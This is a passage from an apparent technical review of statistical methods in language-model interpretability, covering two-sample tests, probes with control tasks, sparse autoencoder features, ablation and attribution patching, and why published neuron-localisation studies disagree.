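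Hotelling's test fails when there are too few inputs. $S$ has an inverse only if $2n - 2 \ge D$, so a layer of 4,096 components needs at least 2,049 inputs per concept. With 200 per concept, there are about 3,700 directions in which the activations don't vary within either concept. In some of these, the two concepts would look perfectly separated even if the labels were shuffled. The test also has little power when $D$ is only slightly smaller than the number of inputs, according to *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (2011). That paper proposes projecting the activations onto a few random directions and applying Hotelling's test there.

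Another remedy is to add a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $S$, replacing $S^{-1}$ with $(S + \lambda I)^{-1}$ (Li, Aue and colleagues, 2016, *An adaptable generalization of Hotelling's T^2 test in high dimension*). The inverse then exists, and rotating the data still doesn't change the result. If every component is standardised first, rotation can change the result, because the scaling depends on the axes.

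### A classifier tested on held-out inputs

Many researchers instead train a classifier to distinguish the two concepts and check whether it beats guessing on new inputs. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Label the activations from one concept 0 and those from the other 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
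3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with the distribution expected from guessing.

If the two distributions are identical, each test answer is a coin flip. With $n_{\text{te}}$ test inputs, the accuracy has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n_{\text{te}}}$. With 200 test inputs, accuracy must exceed about 56% to reach $p < 0.05$ in a one-sided test. If prompts share templates, the researcher should split the data by template.

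The classifier determines what the test can detect. A linear classifier mostly detects differences in means. A more flexible one can detect differences in shape, but usually needs more training data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared samples from a normal distribution with samples from a heavier-tailed distribution that had the same mean and variance. A test using a small neural network was among the best at telling them apart, while the rank-based Mann–Whitney test was the worst.

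Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, worked out how much less power a linear classifier has than the best possible test of means. Their formulas assume that the covariance is known, which avoids the problem with $S^{-1}$. The table applies these formulas to the rotation example, with half of the inputs used to train the classifier and half to test it. It shows each test's chance of a significant result, which would be 5% if there were no true difference.

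| Test | Inputs per concept | Difference on one coordinate | Difference spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each component, Bonferroni | 200 | nearly 100% | 6% |
| Joint test of means | 200 | 30% | 30% |
| Linear classifier | 200 | 11% | 11% |
| Each component, Bonferroni | 1,000 | nearly 100% | 12% |
| Joint test of means | 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Linear classifier | 1,000 | 69% | 69% |

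Testing components separately works far better than testing them jointly when the difference lies on one axis, but it hardly works when the difference is spread across many. The joint tests do equally well in both cases, but they need more inputs because they pick up noise from all 4,096 components. It therefore makes sense to test neurons and sparse autoencoder features individually and the residual stream jointly.

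Ramdas and colleagues conclude that classification is as good as a direct test up to a constant factor. In *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016) use the same formulas to argue that this factor is large, and that the classifier needs at least 6.3 times as many inputs. That may be too high, because setting the two power formulas equal for weak differences across many components gives a factor of $\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 2.5. Rosenblatt and colleagues also simulated 40 inputs with 23 components, and direct tests of the means again had more power than the classifier. One reason is that accuracy ignores how close each answer was, so with 40 inputs it can take only a few dozen values.

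### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions without training a classifier. It requires a kernel $k(x, y)$, which is a function that measures the similarity of two activation vectors. If $X$ and $X'$ are random inputs about cats, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random inputs about dogs, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(X, X')] + E[k(Y, Y')] - 2E[k(X, Y)]$$

The test statistic is the sum of the average similarities within each concept, minus twice the average similarity between concepts. A researcher estimates it by averaging over pairs of inputs and gets a p-value by shuffling the concept labels.

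With the kernel $k(x, y) = x^{\mathsf T} y$, MMD is the distance between the two mean vectors. With a Gaussian kernel, which falls from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. Suppose a component is always 0 on dog prompts, but is +3 on half of the cat prompts and −3 on the other half. Its mean is zero on both concepts, so Hotelling's test, which compares means, has no difference to detect, but MMD with a Gaussian kernel can detect that the distributions differ. Rotating the activations does not change this MMD, because the Gaussian kernel depends only on the distance between vectors.

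MMD is sensitive to every kind of difference, but it may still have little power. In the rotation example, the average squared distance between two prompts is 8,192 (with a standard deviation of 181) when they are about the same concept and 8,193 when they are about different concepts. Detecting such a small difference takes many pairs, so MMD may be less useful on a full layer than on a few selected components.

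### What a significant joint test leaves open

A significant joint test shows that the activation patterns differ, but not which components account for the difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at which features matter most to the classifier, but this can be misleading when components are correlated.

Suppose component 1 differs between cats and dogs by 0.5 standard deviations, component 2 does not differ at all, and the two components have a correlation of 0.9. The best linear classifier weights them in proportion to $S^{-1}\Delta$, which gives 2.6 for component 1 and −2.4 for component 2. Component 2 gets a large weight even though it doesn't respond differently to cats and dogs, because subtracting it removes noise that the two components share.

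A researcher who wants to know roughly where a model responds differently to two concepts can run one joint test per layer. A 32-layer model needs only 32 tests, and their results don't depend on the choice of axes within a layer.

### Held-out accuracy as an effect size

The joint null is even less plausible than the point null for one component, because one difference anywhere in the layer makes it false. Liu and Gandy (2026) note in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that, with enough data, a test of whether two distributions are identical will in practice always reject. Even a classifier with a true accuracy of 51% will be significantly better than chance if the test set is large enough.

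The accuracy itself stays at 51%, so it is more informative than the p-value. It is also easy to relate to $d$. If the activations on both concepts follow bell curves with the same covariance, the best possible accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Psi}{2}\right), \qquad \Psi^2 = \delta^{\mathsf T} \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the vector of true differences and $\Sigma$ is the true covariance. $\Psi$ is the value of $d$ along the direction that separates the concepts best. In the rotation example, $\Psi = 1$ and the best accuracy is 69%.

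A real classifier has to learn the direction, so its accuracy also depends on the number of training inputs. By the formula that Ramdas and colleagues use, a linear classifier in this example would average 53% accuracy with 200 training inputs per concept, 59% with 2,000 and 66% with 20,000. Low accuracy can therefore mean that there was too little training data. As the training data grows, accuracy, unlike $t$, approaches a limit that depends only on the concepts and the type of classifier.

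The researcher can then test whether the accuracy exceeds a chosen minimum, such as 60%, instead of 50%. As with $d$, the researcher can use control pairs of concepts to set the minimum, provided that their classifiers get the same amount of training data.

Liu and Gandy do the reverse and look for evidence that the MMD is below a stated limit. They found that the usual bell-curve approximation can give too many false positives when the limit is small. A version based on resampling controlled the error rate but had less power. The limit is also harder to choose for MMD than for accuracy, because MMD has no natural units.

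### Control tasks

High accuracy on new inputs still doesn't show that a layer represents the concept itself, because the classifier may have learned a separate rule for each word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed using a control task to measure this. They studied classifiers, called probes, that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, matching the number of part-of-speech categories, and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label.

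They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the largest can learn arbitrary labels almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the activations are organised by part of speech. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

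Each word keeps the same control label in every sentence, so a probe can apply what it has memorised to new sentences. Shuffling the label of every prompt would not test memorisation in this way, because a classifier can't predict shuffled labels on new inputs. Its accuracy would be near chance however much it could memorise.

A researcher could take ten cat breeds and ten dog breeds and divide the 20 breeds at random into two groups. If a classifier can tell the random groups apart on new prompts nearly as well as it can tell cats from dogs, it may only be recognising breeds. A stricter check is to test on breeds absent from the classifier's training data. An unseen breed's random group can't be predicted from the other breeds, so accuracy on the random groups should fall to about 50%. If the layer represents the difference between cats and dogs in general, accuracy at telling cats from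 dogs should stay high.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that activations can't contain random labels. Its probing method was 74.5% accurate on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The objection has some force because activations that clearly identify each word make any labelling of words easy to learn, so low selectivity may come from the activations as well as the probe. Even so, when selectivity is low, high accuracy is poor evidence for a general concept.

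Control labels should depend on the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched (copied) into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One control gave all activations at the same position one random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC than the second control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so position alone could not explain their performance.

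### One sparse autoencoder feature or several

A researcher can also test small groups of components, rather than single components or a whole layer. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how many sparse autoencoder features it takes to pick out a concept. They counted an input as a match only if every feature in the group was active.

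In a standard autoencoder with ReLU, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. One feature can therefore separate a concept perfectly only if such a boundary can put all the concept's examples on one side and all other examples on the other. Several features together can enclose a concept that is surrounded by others, but even a group fails if examples of another concept lie inside the region that its own examples span.

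They tested this on 15 concepts: ten classes of photographs and Yelp's star ratings from one to five. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed examples and false matches. With ReLU autoencoders, a group of features gave the best score for 13 of the 15 concepts. For tench, a kind of fish, going from one feature to five raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.77 in one autoencoder. For one-star reviews, using three features raised it only from 0.54 to 0.59.

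The result was very different when they included Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ strongest features on each input. Across both types, a single Top-K feature gave the best score for 12 of the 15 concepts. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a Top-K feature must be among the $k$ strongest to become active, so the other features help set its boundaries. A researcher studying the same model could therefore find that a concept needs one feature or several, depending on the autoencoder.

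These counts show which group size scored best, but the best score can still be far from perfect. The study also counted a group of features as active only when all of them were active. This rule would miss a concept that the autoencoder had split into parts, such as cats split into separate features for Siamese and Persian, because any one of those features is enough to indicate a cat.

They also examined 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a language model, using the first letters of words as concepts. For each letter, they took the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. The tokens that activated the feature closely matched those beginning with the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b", for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox".

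## Does a significant difference show that the model uses the component?

A component can pass every test described so far and still have almost no effect on what the model writes. Suppose a neuron's activation is two standard deviations higher on prompts about cats than on prompts about dogs, but its output weights are all close to zero. The difference is large and would appear again in new prompts. But the neuron adds almost nothing to its layer's output, so the difference hardly affects the rest of the network.

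### A causal criterion

A stricter criterion counts a difference as important only if changing the component changes the model's behaviour on one concept more than on the other. Suppose a researcher disables a component and measures how far the model's accuracy falls on questions about cats ($E_{\text{cat}}$) and on questions about dogs ($E_{\text{dog}}$). The quantity to test is then

$$E_{\text{cat}} - E_{\text{dog}}$$

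Three components with the same activation difference could give very different results.

| Component disabled | Fall on cat questions | Fall on dog questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 points | 1 point |
| 2 | 30 points | 30 points |
| 3 | 0 points | 0 points |

The model clearly needs component 2, perhaps for grammar, but losing it hurts both concepts equally. Only component 1 meets the criterion.

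Disabling almost any component shifts the output probabilities slightly, so an effect of exactly zero is about as implausible as an activation difference of exactly zero. The measured effects also vary with the questions sampled. If disabling a component changes whether the model is right on 10% of questions, and there are 500 questions per concept, the standard error of $E_{\text{cat}} - E_{\text{dog}}$ is about 2 points, so the gap has to be about 4 points to reach $p < 0.05$.

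### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

Ablation can mean several things. Suppose a component averages 8.0 on cat prompts and 7.5 on dog prompts.

| Method | New value on a cat prompt | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | 0 | 8.0 |
| Set it to its overall mean | 7.75 | 0.25 |
| Copy its value from a dog prompt (counterfactual ablation) | 7.5 | 0.5 |

Zeroing the component changes its value by 16 times the difference between the concepts. The later layers may never have received a value near zero from this component during training, so a fall in accuracy could come from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information about cats.

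Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) avoided zeroing in the main experiments of *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* for this reason. They studied 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they found the most important neurons, disabled them, and tested the model on the other tasks. They tried all three methods on Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks from the same domain.

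| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With every method, these falls were larger than those on tasks from other domains. But their size varied between methods, by a factor of eight for physical reasoning. Counterfactual ablation has the largest effects because it adds evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. It makes little sense to compare effect sizes between studies that used different methods.

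### Choosing a control

Removing any 1% of a model's components could damage it, so every study needs a comparison. The most common is removing an equal number of random components. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew three random sets for each model, Kryvosheieva and colleagues drew four, and Jamaa and colleagues drew 15. By the Monte Carlo formula given earlier, even 15 sets can't give a p-value below $1/16 \approx 0.06$ for a single model. A researcher needs at least 19 sets to reach 0.05.

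Random components are also a weak control. A few coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values, and a random 1% will include few of them. If the selected 1% includes many, removing it will harm the model's performance more, even if those coordinates have no special connection to the concept. Random sets with the same mix of layers and typical activation sizes as the selected set would be a fairer comparison.

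Another option is to remove the components at the bottom of the ranking, as Jamaa and colleagues did. They described the bottom 1% as the least involved in the task. But they ranked components by signed $t$, so the bottom components have the most negative values and responded most strongly to the control inputs. A component with $t = -6$ distinguishes the two sets of inputs as well as one with $t = 6$. The components that respond most equally to the two sets have $t$ near zero and are somewhere in the middle of the list.

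The most demanding control uses components selected for another concept. The model probably uses these components too, so if the tested set has a larger effect, that is evidence that it matters for its own concept in particular. Han and colleagues used this kind of control in their main comparison, which checked whether neurons important for one task mattered more within that task's domain than outside it.

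### When removing a component changes nothing

If removing a component has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because another component may carry the same information. Suppose two components each add 0.5 to a signal about cats, and a later neuron responds whenever the signal exceeds 0.4. The neuron still responds when either component is removed, because the signal is still 0.5, and stops only when both are removed. Someone who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

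Testing every pair would reveal the backup in this example, but a layer of 4,096 components has about 8.4 million pairs, and the backup might be in another layer. Researchers usually remove a group of highly ranked components instead. This detects redundancy within the group, but it doesn't show which members caused the effect.

A null result also applies only to the behaviour tested. A component that doesn't affect the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about cats might still affect how it writes a story about a cat.

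### Activation difference times gradient

Llama-3-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so ablating them one at a time would take that many runs for every input. Han and colleagues instead used attribution patching, a much faster approximation.

It starts from pairs of inputs that need different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Let $M$ be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", and let $z$ be a neuron's activation. Replacing the neuron's value from the first sentence with its value from the second changes $M$ by roughly

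$$M(z_{\text{keys}}) - M(z_{\text{key}}) \approx (z_{\text{keys}} - z_{\text{key}})\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial z}$$

The gradient $\partial M/\partial z$ is the rate at which $M$ changes as the activation changes. The model runs once on each sentence, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all the neurons.

| Neuron | Activation difference | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
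| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

Neuron 1 has the largest activation difference but the smallest estimated effect on the verb. Han and colleagues also point out that, in this example, many neurons may respond differently to "key" and "keys" without influencing the choice between "is" and "are".

If the gradient were the same for every pair, a component's average score would be its average activation difference multiplied by that gradient. In practice the gradient varies, so a component can matter even when its average activation doesn't differ. Suppose the activation difference and the gradient are both +1 on half of the pairs and both −1 on the rest. The average activation difference is zero, so ranking components by $t$ would miss this component, but its average score is 1.

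The approximation is linear, so it fails when a large change crosses a threshold. If a neuron affects the output only when its activation is above 1, its gradient at 0.5 is zero, although raising it to 3 might have a large effect. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between two values. Neither method accounts for redundancy. In the earlier example with two components, each has a gradient near zero because a small change in either leaves the signal well above 0.4. The scores are best used to choose candidate components, which the researcher can then test by changing them.

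### An older argument about image classifiers

Before large language models, researchers had a similar argument about class selectivity in networks that classify images. A common index is

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's mean activation on the class that it responds to most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean on all the other classes. For units whose activations are never negative, the index runs from 0 (no preference) to 1 (active on only one class).

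In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much overall accuracy fell when the unit was removed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but found that selectivity did help predict the damage to individual classes. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for finding units that matter to one class, because losing accuracy on one class out of a thousand barely changes the average. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained networks to have less selective units and could often do so without losing accuracy, so networks evidently don't need highly selective units to tell classes apart.

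### Sentences against strings of non-words

The strongest evidence that large activation differences identify important components comes from AlKhamissi and colleagues. They located "language units" in 18 models by comparing activations on sentences with activations on strings of non-words. In ten of the models, they ran ablations and measured performance on language tests, including two collections of grammar tasks and GLUE, a broader set of language-understanding tasks.

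Removing 0.125% of components, or about 164 in a model the size of Llama-3-8B, reduced performance by $d = 0.8$. Removing the same number of random components reduced it by $d = 0.1$. With 1% removed, some models could no longer write English. Before the removal, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Afterward, it mostly repeated the word "fool". With a random 1% removed, it still completed the phrase correctly.

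The models clearly depend on these components, but it is harder to say whether they need them for language in particular. Every task a text-only model does involves text, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't do any task presented in words. Any serious enough damage to a language model would also make it produce gibberish.

They also tried two contrasts that neuroscientists use to find other brain networks: hard versus easy arithmetic, and stories about false beliefs versus stories about outdated photographs. If the arithmetic components supported demanding reasoning, removing them should lower performance most on the hardest mathematics questions. This pattern was clear in only three of ten models, and four of the ten showed the corresponding pattern for the false-belief components.

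### Stories and arithmetic in larger models

Jamaa and colleagues extended these two contrasts to 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, with up to 90 billion parameters. They used 10 stories and 100 arithmetic problems of each kind. They set 1% of components to zero and tested the models on three collections of false-belief questions and three that mostly involved mathematical or visual reasoning.

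Removing the top components did not hurt performance significantly more than removing the control components on any of the six tests. On MATH, a set of 4,914 mathematics questions, removing the bottom components hurt performance significantly more than removing the top or the random ones.

The lack of a significant difference is, on its own, weak evidence that there is no difference, because the comparisons were across only a few models. With 11 models, the average gap between two conditions has to be at least 0.67 times its standard deviation across models to reach $p < 0.05$. With the five models used in the image tests, it has to be at least 1.24 times the standard deviation.

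On all three false-belief tests, removing the components selected with arithmetic did more damage than removing those selected with false-belief stories. This result is harder to explain away, and it is the reverse of what the causal criterion requires. The contrasts may have found components that matter, but not specifically for the ability each contrast was meant to isolate.

### Grammar and parts of speech

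Kryvosheieva and colleagues got a more positive result with their pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each point of grammar, they selected components on 500 pairs and tested the model on the other 500. Removing the top 1% reduced accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random components. Replacing the selected components with their means instead of zeros also reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

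The effect varied widely around the average. Accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, which together account for 63% of the total fall across the seven models. It fell by between 3.92 and 5.54 points in four other models, and by only 0.76 in DeepSeek. Someone who had studied only DeepSeek would have concluded that the selected components had little effect on accuracy.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues checked whether their method might just pick out components with unusually large or variable activations. They split grammatical sentences into two arbitrarily labelled groups and selected components twice on separate data. The two selections shared 1.03% of their members, close to the 1% expected by chance. But $t$ divides by a component's spread, so when the labels are meaningless, a component with extreme activations is about as likely as any other to rank highly. The overlap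 would probably have been about 1% even if extreme components dominated the real selections, so the check doesn't show whether they were responsible for the damage.

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B that help determine whether the next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They used 2,400 unfinished sentences in which the part of speech of the next word was predictable. Their method had three steps:

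1. Use integrated gradients to find the 5% of neurons in each layer that contribute most to the next word in each sentence.
2. For each layer and part of speech, keep the 100 neurons that appear most often.
3. Use a chi-squared test to drop neurons that appear about equally often for all four parts of speech, allowing for how common each one is.

The first two steps left 6,623 neurons, and 5,228 of them (79%) passed the test at $p < 0.05$. The next step was to disable these neurons and count how often the predicted word changed its part of speech.

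| Original prediction | Selected neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

Removing these neurons has a large effect, given that they are only 1.1% of the model's neurons. But the method picked them partly for their influence on the next word, so we would expect removing them to have at least as much effect as removing random ones. The 1,395 neurons that failed the chi-squared test would have been a better control, because they also influence the next word but have no clear link to a part of speech.

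Saki Norouzi and colleagues also seem to have disabled all the selected neurons together, including those for other parts of speech. The 46.3% therefore doesn't show that verbs depend on "verb neurons". Testing that would require disabling only the neurons selected for verbs and comparing the effects on verbs and nouns.

### Neurons for one domain, tested on another

Han and colleagues made this kind of comparison in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they ranked neurons by activation difference times gradient and took the top 0.1%. Replacing these neurons' values reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

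| Neurons selected for | Fall in the same domain | Fall in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The test counted only the effects of a task's neurons on tasks that were not used to select them, because an effect on the original task was almost guaranteed.

For social reasoning, the gap was not statistically significant ($p = 0.074$), although the fall was four times as large within the domain as outside it. The test shuffled the domain labels of whole tasks, and only nine tasks were social, so the evidence is weak. The weak result also fits the inconsistent findings on false-belief stories in the other studies.

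Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary. Social tasks mention people and feelings, and physical tasks mention objects and materials. The selected neurons might therefore respond to the topic rather than support the reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, an early model that can process the words but can't do the reasoning tasks. Its selected neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

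### Why the studies disagree

The designs differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Inputs | Component | Ranked by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, language | 240 per set | Layer output | $t$ | Severe damage in all ten models |
| Jamaa and colleagues, false beliefs | 10 per set | Layer output | $t$ | No more damage than controls |
| Jamaa and colleagues, arithmetic | 100 per set | Layer output | $t$ | No more damage than controls |
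| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | 500 pairs | Layer output | $t$ | 7.6 points, against 1.7 for random components |
| Saki Norouzi and colleagues | 2,400 sentences | Neuron | Integrated gradients | 41% of predictions changed, against 4% |
| Han and colleagues | 204 to 2,664 pairs per task | Neuron | Difference × gradient | 25.9 points, against 2.5 in other domains |

Ten stories per condition are very few for ranking over 100,000 components. Even if no component had a true difference, the top 1% would have observed differences above about $d = 1.1$ with 10 inputs per set, compared with 0.21 with 240. If the true differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, the observed differences from two separate experiments would correlate at about 0.56 with 10 inputs per set and 0.97 with 240. Many of the components selected with the false-belief stories could therefore have been selected by chance.

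The number of inputs can't explain the failure with arithmetic, because each set had 100. The choice of problems is a more likely reason. The hard problems used numbers from 100 to 200, the easy ones used numbers up to 20, and both sets had only addition and subtraction. A component that responds to large numbers would rank highly whether or not it helps with calculation. The MATH questions cover subjects such as geometry and probability, so most of them require much more than adding larger numbers. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding other operations, logic puzzles and memory tasks to the contrast.

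Sentences and strings of non-words differ in nearly everything a language model processes, so the top of that ranking probably includes many components that the model needs for any text. The two inputs in each of Han and colleagues' pairs are similar but have different correct answers, so a difference in activation is more likely to be relevant to the answer.

The ranking rule probably matters too. Both studies that used gradients found large effects. Gradients measure a component's influence on the output, which a plain activation difference does not. These two studies also removed neurons, while the others removed coordinates of a layer's output, whose axes are partly arbitrary. Zeroing such a coordinate erases everything the earlier layers have added to it, which may include information about many things besides the concept.

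Removing more components can make the damage look less specific. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing the top 0.05% of neurons reduced accuracy by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points outside it. Removing 5% reduced it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, so the ratio of the loss within the domain to the loss outside it fell from 13 to 2.6. If a study removes too many components, every set it tests may appear to matter for every domain.

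To test the ranking rule directly, a researcher could take one model and one set of matched pairs, rank the same neurons by $d$ and by difference times gradient, and compare the effects of removing equal numbers from the top of each list. Until someone does this, the comparison between studies only suggests that using gradients explains the differing results. In the existing results, a high $t$ is not enough by itself to show that the model uses a component, since it only sometimes picks out components that matter.

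### Differences that are useful anyway

The causal criterion is too strict for some purposes. Suppose a company wants to know when its chatbot is asked for help with a crime. A component whose activation is reliably higher on such requests would be useful for detecting them, even if removing it didn't change the chatbot's answers.

Saki Norouzi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the part of speech of the next word from which of 97 selected neurons in the last layer were among the top contributors. It was right on 91% of new sentences, compared with about 42% for always guessing "noun". That accuracy doesn't depend on what happens when someone disables the neurons. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that small sets of language units predicted recordings from human language areas better than random units did, which could be useful to a neuroscientist regardless of the ablation results.

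If the model's behaviour doesn't depend on a component, further training could change what the component responds to without visibly changing the model's answers. An alarm based on the component would then stop working, and nobody would notice unless they tested it again. Changing the component also wouldn't change the behaviour it detects.

Using a component as an alarm also requires a much larger difference than statistical significance does. Suppose one request in 1,000 is for help with a crime, and activations on these requests and on ordinary ones follow bell curves with equal spread, separated by $d = 2$. A threshold that catches half of the crime requests would also be triggered by 2.3% of ordinary ones, so only about 2% of alarms would be genuine. With $d = 4$, a threshold could catch 84% of the crime requests, and about 38% of alarms would be genuine.
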